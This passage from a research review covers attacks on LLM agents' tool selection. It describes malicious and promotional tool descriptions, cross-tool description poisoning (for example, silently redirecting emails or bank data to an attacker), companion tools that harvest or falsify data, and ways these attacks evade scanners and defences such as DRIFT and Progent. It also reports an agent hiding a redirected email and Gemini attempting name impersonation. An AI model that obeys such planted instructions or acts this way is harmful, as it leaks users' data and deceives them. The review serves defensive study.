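- If it chose some other tool, TSA blends the description with one that worked earlier.
- If it chose no tool, the text has probably drifted away from the task, and TSA uses successful descriptions to bring it back.

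The rewriting model also receives examples of winning and losing descriptions, each with its perplexity. The output is the winning description with the lowest perplexity. Preparing one description took about four and a half minutes, slightly longer than ToolHijacker needed in the same tests.

In the example Dai and colleagues give, the malicious tool's finished description states the legitimate tool's function in nearly the original words, adds that the tool is reliable and precise, and contains no command.

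### Results on newer models

Dai and colleagues tested all three attacks on GPT-5 and Qwen3.8 27B, the newest models in their study, and on three older models. The tasks came from MetaTool and from TSABench, a new set based on real MCP servers. They used no retriever and gave the agent ten tools, always including the malicious one and the legitimate tool it imitated. These rates therefore measure the second factor in the calculation above, the chance that the malicious tool is chosen once it is shortlisted.

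Each cell gives the ASR in percent on TSABench and then on MetaTool.

| Model | AMA | ToolHijacker | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (TSA's shadow model) | 73.1 / 53.9 | 75.2 / 83.0 | 88.7 / 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 77.3 / 59.6 | 42.6 / 58.2 | 90.8 / 74.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.8 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 66.0 | 79.4 / 78.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 73.8 / 51.1 | 71.6 / 62.4 | 75.2 / 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67.4 / 63.8 | 80.9 / 88.7 | 92.1 / 90.1 |

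ToolHijacker still worked on GPT-5 more than a year after Shi and colleagues first published it. TSA did better on every model, although its lead over AMA on Qwen3.8 and TSABench was only about a point. Dai and colleagues ran the rival attacks themselves, so Shi or Mo might have got better results with their own methods.

The malicious tool is a reworded copy of a legitimate tool on the same list, so a model with no preference between them would pick the malicious one in about half the cases where it picked either. Without an attack, Llama 3.3 70B picked the correct TSABench tool for 81.7% of requests, so its baseline for comparison with these percentages is about 41%. Dai and colleagues' simplest version of TSA, which only rephrases the description repeatedly, reached 40%. On GPT-5, the baseline is about 46%, so TSA roughly doubled the malicious tool's share.

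The attack looks stronger when more legitimate tools suit the task. With three such tools on the list instead of one, TSA succeeded in 75.9% of cases, while a selector with no preference would pick the malicious tool at most a quarter of the time. Lengthening the list from 10 tools to 20 lowered TSA's attack success rate against GPT-5 from 92.1% to 85.1% on TSABench and made no difference on MetaTool.

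The results for GPT-5 and Qwen3.8 don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (June 2026), a study of tools that web pages offer to agents, gives some evidence on whether newer models resist better. It compared two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of five attacks that relied on how a tool was described, three worked less often on the newer models, with average success falling from 74% to 59%, from 52% to 39% and from 35% to 17%. The fourth stayed at 36%, and the fifth never worked on either group.

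Results for individual models differed widely from these averages. The most successful of the five attacks worked 78% of the time on GPT-5.4, slightly more often than on GPT-4o (72%), but only 38% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6. Some newer models are harder to fool with descriptions, but not all are.

### Would a person notice?

Some agents show the user a tool's description and ask for approval before calling it, so an attacker's description also has to avoid making the user suspicious. Shi and colleagues say that ToolHijacker's descriptions contain no jarring or obvious instructions. Dai and colleagues dispute this, because the descriptions they produced with ToolHijacker included phrases telling the agent always to choose the tool.

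Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to rank six descriptions of the same tool from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). Legitimate descriptions had an average rank of 4.03, TSA's 4.00, AMA's 3.81 and ToolHijacker's 2.68. Participants found ToolHijacker's text clearly more suspicious than the legitimate text, but the differences for TSA and AMA were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people can't distinguish TSA's descriptions from legitimate ones, but a study with 20 participants could easily miss a small difference.

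Automatic checks gave similar results. A language model instructed to look for malicious descriptions flagged 85.3% of ToolHijacker's entries on TSABench and none of TSA's or AMA's. The four scanners built for MCP tools flagged at most 6.4% of TSA's entries on either dataset. However, when TSA's search was stopped too early, many descriptions kept traces of the original appeal, and the language model detected 54% of them in one such test. In Shi and colleagues' own tests of defences against ToolHijacker, most malicious entries also got through.

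### How realistic are the tests?

A ToolHijacker entry works on only one kind of request. When Shi and colleagues tested an entry prepared for one task on 600 requests from six other tasks, GPT-4o never chose it. An attacker who wants to intercept many kinds of request needs either many entries or a vaguer one, like those in AMA's untargeted tests. Those vaguer entries worked much less well on GPT-4o mini.

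The test requests may also have been easier to anticipate than real ones. Language models helped write both the attacker's invented requests and the test requests, and each test request clearly belonged to its target task. Real users can be vague, ask for several things at once or refer back to earlier messages. AMA's simulated jobs involve several steps, but its targeted attacker already knows which tools the agent has.

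ToolHijacker was also tested on an unusually simple selection task. The prompt shows only tool names and descriptions, and the model must answer with one name, so it can't ask the user a question, decline to use a tool or try a second one. The attacker's test runs also use the same form of prompt as the target. Dai and colleagues tested ToolHijacker with a more realistic prompt from an MCP client, which lets the agent answer without a tool. The attack still succeeded in most cases on all but one of the models.

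The most important assumption is that the malicious tool is already in the agent's tool pool. *MalTool* (2026) treats getting users to install a malicious tool and getting agents to select it as two separate steps. The full calculation therefore has a third factor:

$$P(\text{chosen}) = P(\text{in pool}) \times P(\text{shortlisted} \mid \text{in pool}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{shortlisted})$$

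All three attacks set the first factor, the chance that the malicious tool is in the agent's pool, to 1. If only one agent in a hundred had the tool in its pool, ToolHijacker's 88.2% on GPT-4o and ToolBench would fall to about 0.9% of requests for the target task across all agents. If an agent searches an open registry by itself, publishing the tool there may be enough to bring this chance close to 1.

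Dai and colleagues acknowledge that TSA can't work if nobody installs the tool. They published a harmless version of their server on an MCP platform, and an agent chose its tool every time in a simulated session. But they set up that session themselves, so the result doesn't measure how many other users would have installed the server.

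## Can ordinary promotional wording bias tool selection?

ToolHijacker, AMA and TSA promote malicious tools. Honest providers also want agents to choose their tools, because marketplaces often charge users per call, so more calls mean more revenue. A provider can write a description that reads like an advertisement without breaking any rule or hiding any instruction.

It isn't clear how much money is at stake. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, estimate that developers on RapidAPI together earn at least 3.24 million dollars a year, based on 9 billion calls a month at the lowest price the marketplace recommends. They don't know how many of those calls come from agents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, a study of promotional text in MCP tools, put the possible gain from manipulating the choice of web search tools at over 200,000 dollars a year. This is too high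 because of an arithmetic error. The paper lists yearly revenue of 310,250 dollars for Brave Search, about three quarters of the total it uses, but its own inputs (1,700 paying users, 10 calls a day, 5 dollars per 1,000 calls) give 31,025 dollars.

### How evenly do models choose without advertising?

Blankenstein and colleagues put together ten groups of five RapidAPI tools that do the same job, such as turning addresses into coordinates. Each group had 100 requests that any of its tools could handle. The researchers ran every request five times and rotated the list so that each tool came first once. They then measured how far the choices were from an even split:

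$$\delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left| P_i - \frac{1}{K} \right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of tools, and $P_i$ is the share of calls that tool $i$ receives. The value of $\delta$ is the share of calls that would have to go to a different tool to make the split even. If one tool gets 60% of the calls and the other four get 10% each, $\delta$ is 0.4.

The average over the ten groups ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some tools received ten times as many calls as others that did the same job. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the largest Qwen3 model mostly favoured the same tools, so a provider that gets fewer calls than its competitors from one of these models probably gets fewer from the others too.

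On the three models with published correlations, the number of promotional words in a tool's description correlated only weakly (0.09 to 0.13) with how often the model chose the tool. A close match between description and request was a better predictor, though not a reliable one for GPT-4.1 mini. The study could easily have missed an effect of wording because it included only 50 tools, which differed in many ways at once. Experiments that change only one description are a better test.

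Text outside the tool entry can also affect which tool a model selects. After Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection tool, that tool's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A provider might therefore benefit from wide online coverage, although ordinary training data would contain far less text about any single tool.

### Which claims work best?

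In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*), Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool, one with an edited description. They ran 258 requests from a standard benchmark, each with the tools in both orders. The table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited copy to correct uses of the original, so 1.0 means the edit made no difference.

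| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective tool, plus a request to call it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim to be the most effective tool | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Request to call it whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Claim that Google developed it | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Claim of 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
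| Longer wording | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Six edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The strongest single edit contains an instruction to the model, so it goes beyond ordinary advertising. But the claim of effectiveness worked well without the instruction. That claim was untrue, since the two tools were identical.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, separated praise from information more strictly. The praise contained no numbers and did not describe what the tool could do, and neutral filler text kept the descriptions about equally long. Wang set the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between pairs of tools, with each pair shown in both orders. Wang tested nano on 11 kinds of task and mini on three. The table shows the change in how often the model chose the tool, in percentage points.

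| Addition to the description | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives, such as "world-class" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity with developers | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement by experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promise of good results | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| A checkable specification | +28 | +40 |

With all four kinds of praise, nano chose the tool 96% of the time, up from 53%, and mini chose it 90% of the time, up from 47%. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as one superlative. The effect of promised results was too small to be statistically reliable for either model, as was the effect of endorsements for nano.

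Wang then repeated the test on three held-out kinds of task, two of them for mini. The combined praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically reliable effect in this smaller test, which could have missed effects of up to 16 to 26 points.

### Position, names and length

A tool's position in the list also has a large effect. When Faghih and colleagues left both descriptions unchanged, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second. The tools' names, which ended in 1 and 2, may explain some of this difference. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that such a number alone could drastically change which tool a model chose.

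Combined praise had slightly more influence than position, shifting selection by 43 or 44 points compared with 36. The position figure comes from Wang's tests with identical descriptions, where both GPT-5.4 models chose the first tool about 86% of the time and the second about 14%. That is a 72-point lead, but a 36-point shift from an even split. When the tool was second in the list, praise raised the share of times nano chose it from 29% to 98%, and mini from 8% to 82%.

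Not every model favours the first tool. In an earlier, exploratory part of Wang's work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral descriptions only 21% of the time. Providers usually can't choose where their tools appear in the list, but if the host lists tools in the retriever's order, wording that improves a tool's ranking also moves it up the list.

The evidence on names is mixed. In *MPMA*, Wang and colleagues added the word "best" to a tool's name. Most models then chose that tool every time, but GPT-4o sometimes chose it less often than chance. Blankenstein and colleagues found that replacing names with random characters had small and inconsistent effects. These results are compatible because adding "best" makes a claim about the tool, while a random name only removes information.

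Length seems to matter least. Longer wording helped with GPT-4.1 but not with Qwen2.5-7B, and Blankenstein and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and tool selection.

### Advertising copy and repeated revision

*MPMA* (Wang et al.) tested eight MCP tools, each against five competitors with the same function and reworded descriptions. A tool whose description began by calling it the best in the world was selected every time in nearly all settings. GPT-4o then wrote less blatant advertisements in four styles, labeled authoritative, emotional, exaggerated and subliminal. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines texts and keeps the best ones, made these advertisements look less suspicious.

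The authoritative style did best on four of the five models, with success rates of 95% to 100%. However, after the genetic algorithm's revisions, the published example of this style no longer mentions experts and just calls the tool trustworthy, practical and easy to use. The unrevised authoritative descriptions also did best on four models, so appeals to authority probably help.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Each tool had only ten test requests, most of which differed just in a detail such as a city name, and many results were exactly 0% or 100%. Wang and colleagues also assumed that, without advertising, each of the six tools would get 16.67% of the calls, but Blankenstein and colleagues' results show that models rarely choose so evenly.

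ToolTweak imitates how a provider might use sales statistics to revise a tool's wording. Over ten rounds, a language model rewrites the tool's name and description, using how often an agent chose the previous version as feedback. The tests used five-tool groups like those in *BiasBusters*, with the tools listed in random order. Sneh and colleagues compared the best version with a fixed text containing praise for the tool, claims that it was trusted by OpenAI, was actively maintained and had 100,000 users, and an instruction to call it whenever possible. The figures are the percentage of requests for which the agent chose the tool.

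| Model | Original | ToolTweak | Fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 |

The fixed text did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models, even though ToolTweak's figures are the best of ten rounds. A provider willing to make such claims therefore doesn't need an elaborate search. ToolTweak still reached about 60% without knowing the users' requests or the competing tools, compared with about 80% with full knowledge.

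### Do newer or larger models resist better?

Blankenstein and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and found that the larger ones chose more evenly among tools. But their tests measured uneven choice in general, not resistance to promotional wording.

The evidence on advertising shows no such trend. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was the most affected by promotional wording of the ten models that Faghih and colleagues compared. In 87.2% of cases, it used the tool whose description included a claim of effectiveness and a request to call the tool, and it never used the original. It also strongly favoured a tool described as trusted by OpenAI (76.0% against 8.8%). Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences, but they did not test this directly.

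In *MPMA*, GPT-4o was the most resistant model, though not the newest. It chose the tools with less blatant advertisements 22% of the time on average, compared with 63% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 74% for Qwen3, 79% for DeepSeek-V3 and 92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Wang's exploratory tests compared a sales-heavy description with a neutral one on five models. DeepSeek-V3 chose the sales-heavy version in 95.5% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 67.5%, with the three OpenAI models in between. Claude's lower rate is partly due to its preference for the second tool in the list, which often outweighed the wording. On the two kinds of task where it had little preference for either position, it chose the sales-heavy description 89% of the time.

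None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The results so far suggest that the choice of model greatly affects this bias, but that using a newer or larger model doesn't reliably prevent it.

### When does the user lose out?

Suppose `exchange_rates` has a competitor, `rate_finder`, which returns the same live rates. Both charge 1 dollar per 1,000 calls, and an agent makes 10,000 calls a month. If `rate_finder` adds praise and its share of the calls rises from 53% to 96%, as in Wang's test on nano, the user still pays 10 dollars and gets the same rates. Only the provider of `exchange_rates` loses, because its income falls from 4.70 dollars to 40 cents.

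Now suppose `rate_finder` charges $5 per 1,000 calls. The same change raises the user's monthly bill from $31.20 to $48.40. If the entries don't state prices, even a careful model can't take them into account. None of the five studies tested tools with different prices.

Wang did test differences in quality, by praising a tool that couldn't do the job. Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language, even when it was praised, but praise often led nano to choose one whose numerical limit was too low. The table shows how often each model chose the inadequate tool without praise and with all four kinds of praise.

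| Task | Praised tool's limit | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 50% → 80% | not tested |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 8% → 68% | 0% → 43% |
| Run code for 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 8% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Book a meeting for 40 people | 5 people | 5% → 35% | 0% → 0% |
| Email 120 people | 3 recipients | 0% → 20% | not tested |
| Analyse 250,000 rows | 1,000 rows | 3% → 13% | 0% → 0% |

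Mini made far fewer of these mistakes than nano, but when the tools were equally good, praise influenced both models to about the same degree. A more capable model may therefore protect users better when the description contains a clear reason to reject a tool. Listing the limits in separate fields also helped nano.

To test privacy, Wang compared a tool that required unnecessary access to personal data with one that didn't. Praise made nano choose the intrusive tool only about 3 percentage points more often, and mini never chose it. But the descriptions disclosed what data each tool required, and the request specified that no personal data was needed. Real users rarely specify this, and a provider may not mention the data collection.

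### Where does promotion become an attack?

One view is that favoring the tool with the better description is appropriate, because models need good descriptions to choose well. *From Docs to Descriptions* examined 10,831 MCP servers and drew up a quality standard based on accuracy, stated function, completeness and conciseness. Servers that met it were up to 260% more likely to be chosen over others with the same function. This preference rewards providers for giving the model useful information. Some of the edits that Faghih and colleagues tested are also good practice, such as adding usage examples, which MCP's own guidance recommends.

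Faghih and colleagues argue that a description need not match what the tool does, and that the model cannot verify it. They propose giving agents independent records of how tools have performed. The model cannot verify factual claims in a description either. In an exploratory test, Wang added invented statistics and endorsements to a description already full of praise, which made almost no overall difference. Providers may therefore have little reason to back up their praise with facts.

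Shen and colleagues' examples of preference manipulation attacks include words such as "recommended", "most secure" and "fastest", as well as descriptions packed with search terms. Taken literally, these examples would make a provider who truthfully calls a tool the fastest an attacker. Wang and colleagues likewise call the server in *MPMA* malicious, although its only stated purpose is to earn money from calls or advertising.

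Accurate descriptions can also shift a model's choice, so a shift alone doesn't separate promotion from attack. It makes more sense to look at what the text does. An instruction to call the tool whenever possible is an attempt to control the model and contains no information about the tool. A false claim about the tool's users or maintenance is deception, even if the tool works. Copying a competitor's name is impersonation. Gemini tried this during the ToolTweak tests after its rewrites had failed to get the tool called more often, but the software rejected the duplicate name.

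Vague praise is harder to classify because nobody can prove that a weather tool isn't "world-class". People are used to discounting such language in advertisements, but the models in these studies often didn't discount it.

Competition also pushes honest providers towards praise. In Wang's economic model, praise multiplies a tool's appeal by a factor $\kappa$, and the agent picks each tool in proportion to its appeal. With two equally good tools, a provider who adds praise gains

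$$\frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}$$

of its fair share of the calls, whether or not the competitor also uses praise. Wang's data put $\kappa$ at about 23 for nano and 10 for mini, which gives gains of 92% and 82%. A few extra words cost almost nothing, so both providers add them, and each ends up with half the calls again. Neither has gained anything, but whichever stops first loses most of its calls.

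One result from *MPMA* suggests that promotional wording may not always make models favor a tool. Wang and colleagues offered models eight tools for telling the time, six with promotional text and two with plain descriptions. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a plain one every time and said they preferred the most straightforward tool. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose promotional ones. The test covered only one kind of tool, but it suggests that a plain description can sometimes be an advantage when most competing tools use promotional text.

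## Can a tool description do harm when its tool is never chosen?

An agent's model reads the description of every tool in its context, including tools it never uses. An attacker can therefore publish a tool whose description changes how the agent uses other, trusted tools, even if the agent never selects the malicious tool or runs its code. This attack is called cross-tool description poisoning, or tool shadowing.

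For the demonstration in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), researchers connected the coding agent Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending emails and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. In the adding tool's description, they gave an invented technical reason for sending all emails to a different address. When a user asked Cursor to email a named recipient, it used the trusted email tool to send the message to the attacker instead and didn't mention the change.

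A user would have had little chance to notice the attack, because agents often show only a simplified version of a tool's description and the log listed only the trusted tool. Invariant Labs did not name the model behind Cursor or report a success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the attack is possible.

The software developer Simon Willison compared such cases to confused deputy attacks, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate access. Here the deputy is the agent, which has permission to send the user's emails.

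### Two ways to attack a bank transfer

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to move 5,000 dollars between accounts. The agent has four tools, which verify the user, transfer money, send emails and back up account information. Normally, the agent verifies the user and then makes the transfer.

Suppose an attacker controls the backup tool and writes in its description that account information must go to a certain email address before any transfer. The agent now verifies the user, emails the account information to the attacker and makes the transfer. It never calls the backup tool. An attacker who relied on winning selection would need a different kind of tool:

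| | Winning selection | Poisoning the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious entry | A rival transfer tool | A backup tool that the task doesn't need |
| What the agent must do | Prefer it to the honest transfer tool | Read its description and follow it |
| Tools that run | Verification, malicious transfer tool | Verification, honest email tool, honest transfer tool |
| If the agent calls only honest tools | The attack fails | The attack can still succeed |

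In formal terms, the model $\pi$ picks its next action from the agent's history $m_t$ and the descriptions of all $n$ tools:

$$a_t \sim \pi\big(m_t, \{d_1, \dots, d_n\}\big)$$

The attacker replaces one or more tool descriptions and succeeds if the malicious action then appears at any step. The descriptions are part of the input at every step, so the poisoned text can influence the agent repeatedly.

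To do harm, the poisoned entry must still be in the agent's context. If a retriever selects which tools the agent sees, a tool for adding numbers would rarely be shortlisted for a request about email, however harmful its description. The attacker would then have to make the entry resemble the requests it is meant to corrupt. Agents that load every tool don't have this protection.

### How often models obey

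MCPTox, the 2025 benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, is based on 353 tools from its 45 real servers. For each test case, a language model wrote an ordinary user request and a poisoned tool entry. Wang and colleagues then checked by hand that one of the server's real tools could carry out the attacker's instruction. The paper's summary gives 1,348 cases, but its three types add up to 1,497:

- **Imitated function (224 cases).** The poisoned tool copies a common function, such as telling the time. Its description requires an unrelated action first, such as reading a private key.
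- **Rule for other actions (548 cases).** The poisoned tool poses as a background check. Its description requires the agent to read the key before any file operation, for example.
- **Changed argument (725 cases).** The description changes a value in another tool's call, such as the recipient of an email. Invariant Labs' email demonstration was of this type.

The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent for some of the models. The last column also includes two variants of each attack with a stock phrase added for emphasis.

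| Model | Imitated function | Rule for other actions | Changed argument | Average with variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 43.6 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 57.1 | 79.7 | 70.9 |
| Phi-4 | 45.5 | 65.5 | 81.3 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.1 | 43.4 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.9 | 47.2 | 67.5 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 47.7 | 42.4 | 65.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 13.6 | 10.1 | 37.1 | 23.7 |
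| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.9 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.5 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 24.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.7 | 1.2 | 19.3 | 14.9 |

The average over all 20 model settings was 36.5%. Changing an argument worked best, probably because the agent still calls the tool the user's request requires, with only one wrong value.

The stock phrases made little difference on average, but the one marking the instruction as important cut the success rate of changed arguments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 47.7% to 6.4%.

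Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The evidence is stronger for reasoning than for size. Turning on reasoning more than doubled the attack success rate (ASR) on all four Qwen3 models, perhaps because reasoning makes a model more thorough about meeting every condition in its tool entries. In the AdapTools study of poisoned tool outputs, however, reasoning made Qwen3-8B somewhat safer. Size had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, the ASR was 41.8% for the 8B model, 27.1% for 14B, 58.5% for 32B and 50.6% for 235B.

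Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. When an attack failed, the agent had usually ignored the poisoned description. In 18.9% of failures, it called the poisoned tool itself. MCPTox doesn't count this as a successful attack, but it could also harm the user. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training rarely helps because it targets harmful content, while here the agent makes an ordinary-looking call to a legitimate tool.

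These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Attacks have also improved. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the second type of attack, and its highest ASR was 84.2%, on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It measured 48.2% on the same model with MCPTox's original descriptions, while MCPTox reports between 1% and 7% for that model and type of attack. Results can therefore depend heavily on the test set-up.

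### Tools that attach themselves to other tools

In another kind of attack, the malicious tool does run, but only because the agent is using a different tool. Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances*, call this cross-tool harvesting and polluting. They presented it at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026. It has three steps:

1. The attacker picks a popular tool and publishes a companion that claims to prepare its input or check its output.
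2. When a task requires the popular tool, the agent also calls the companion, just before or just after it.
3. The companion harvests data by asking for it in its arguments, or pollutes the task by returning false information.

One popular tool finds financial news but requires a company's stock market symbol. The researchers offered the agent a companion tool that looks up these symbols. The agent called it first, even though its model, GPT-4o mini, could supply the symbols without it. Such a companion can return the wrong company's symbol, and in one test run, the attack replaced Netflix with Nike. Another companion, presented as a way to validate stock data, raised the prices by 10%. A third, presented as a way to check locations, collected the user's current location.

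Li, Cui and colleagues built an automatic tester called Chord to find out how many existing tools were exposed. They ran it on 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used kits for building agents. For each tool, GPT-4o wrote one companion to run before it and another to run after it, and Chord tried each on five requests.

Companions entered the agent's sequence of calls for 50 of the 66 tools. They harvested data in 48 cases and polluted information in 45. A tool counted as exposed after one success in five attempts, a generous standard, but many of the attacks were reliable. Among the exposed LangChain tools, the median companion entered the sequence on all five requests when placed before the tool and on three when placed after it.

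It was generally easier for a companion to run before a tool than after it. With GPT-4o, LangChain companions succeeded in 75.2% of attempts to run before the tool and 42.4% of attempts to run after it. The rates were 57.9% and 21.3% with gpt-oss-120B, and 25.9% and 13.5% with Llama 4 Scout, which often failed to identify how the two tools were related.

Existing defences gave limited protection. In a smaller test on ten tools, the agent called a companion before the tool 77.8% of the time and after it 73.3% of the time. Filtering out tools that the task didn't need lowered these rates to 67.4% and 56.5%. A detector that scanned tool outputs for injections had almost no effect. Both defences have little to detect, because a companion looks relevant to the task and its output can look exactly like a legitimate tool's.

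### Why fixing the plan in advance fails

Shi, Wang and colleagues tested five existing defences against cross-tool description poisoning on an agent running GPT-4o. They used the 97 user tasks from AgentDojo and poisoned about 40% of the tools in each environment, mostly ones that agents rarely use. The added text was an official-looking instruction to call a more sensitive tool first, for example to send the attacker money or forward the user's emails. This attacker is powerful, controlling five of the eleven tools in the banking environment.

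The table gives percentages of the 97 tasks before and after adding each defence. The last row is Tool-Guard, the researchers' own defence. The baselines differ because each defence had its own comparison run, and the attacks on DRIFT and Progent included extra text aimed at those defences.

| Defence | ASR | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | 42.3 → 19.6 | 80.4 → 76.3 | 44.3 → 64.9 |
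| Tool filtering | 42.3 → 10.3 | 78.4 → 69.1 | 48.5 → 55.7 |
| Repeating the user's request | 39.2 → 43.3 | 76.3 → 85.6 | 50.5 → 57.7 |
| DRIFT | 20.6 → 24.7 | 76.3 → 68.0 | 54.6 → 44.3 |
| Progent | 32.0 → 19.6 | 73.2 → 43.3 | 48.5 → 13.4 |
| Tool-Guard | 43.3 → 2.1 | 76.3 → 72.2 | 54.6 → 58.8 |

Tool filtering did best of the five existing defences. Repeating the user's request after each tool call didn't help, and neither did DRIFT. The attack success rate (ASR) rose with both, but both increases amount to only four tasks and could be chance. Progent stopped some attacks, but the agent then completed few of the users' tasks.

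Both DRIFT and Progent had done much better against poisoned tool outputs. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the attack success rate fell from 51.7% to 1.7%, and *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reported that it fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

DRIFT has a model write a plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan lists the necessary calls in order, with a checklist of permitted arguments for each. Li, Liu and colleagues assume there is "no risk of injection attacks" at this point because no outside data have arrived yet. But the planner needs information about the tools to name them in a plan, and that information can include a poisoned description.

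In the bank example, the planner could read the backup tool's description and plan three calls, with the attacker's address as the permitted recipient of the email. DRIFT would then let the agent send the email because the call matches the plan. DRIFT also removes suspicious instructions, but it looks for them only in tool outputs.

Progent has the same weakness, although it enforces its rules more strictly. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools and writes a policy, a set of rules about which calls and arguments to allow. Shi, He and colleagues assume that the model reads "only trusted content" at this stage. Ordinary program code then checks every call against the policy. In the revised version of Progent, a logic solver also checks every change to the policy, and any change that would allow more calls needs approval. If $A(P_i)$ is the set of calls that policy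 $P_i$ allows, then without such approvals

$$A(P_0) \supseteq A(P_1) \supseteq A(P_2) \supseteq \dots$$

The set can only shrink, so a poisoned web page can't add a permission later, but if the email to the attacker is already in $A(P_0)$, the rule doesn't remove it. For its test, *Think Twice Before You Act* cites an earlier version of Progent, but the revised version still writes its first policy from the tool list. Progent also has a mode in which a person reviews that policy, and a careful reviewer might notice an unfamiliar email address.

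ACE, another defence, plans with imaginary tools, without reading any real tool's description, and then looks for real tools that match. A poisoned description can't add a step to such a plan, but it can still get its own tool selected during matching. When Li, Cui and colleagues described a malicious fare-lookup tool in words close to ACE's description of its imaginary one, ACE with GPT-4o always chose it over the legitimate tool.

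### Isolated planning

Tool-Guard tries to separate the poisoned description from the tool it is meant to misuse. Shi, Wang and colleagues chose this over scanning descriptions for references to other tools, because many such references are honest and a description can influence the agent without one. The defence, which they call isolated planning, works as follows:

1. Tool-Guard keeps two lists of tools. The "influenced" list starts out empty, and the other list contains every tool.
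2. The planner proposes a next step from each list separately, reading only that list's descriptions. It can also answer that no tool on the list is suitable.
3. If both lists produce a tool call, Tool-Guard picks one by a fixed rule or at random. If neither does, the agent stops.
4. Before the call runs, a language model checks whether the tool fits the user's task. A second check asks whether the arguments, such as an account number, come from the user's request or an earlier result.
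5. If the call passes both checks, it runs. If it fails, Tool-Guard moves the tool that the agent tried to call to the influenced list, and the planner tries again.

In the bank example, the planner first proposes emailing the account information to the attacker. The attacker's address is not in the user's request, so the second check fails. Tool-Guard then moves the legitimate email tool to the influenced list and leaves the poisoned backup tool where it is. When the planner considers the email tool again, its input no longer includes the backup tool's description, so nothing prompts it to send the email. It proposes the transfer when it works from the other list. The agent can still send an email if the user later asks for one.

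With GPT-4o, Tool-Guard reduced successful attacks from 42 to two in the 97 tasks, and the agent completed four fewer tasks when there was no attack. The attack success rate fell from 52.6% to zero on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 32.0% to 1.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-4o mini and no attack, Tool-Guard used about 45% more tokens than an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. DRIFT took 7.3 times as long and Progent 1.2 times.

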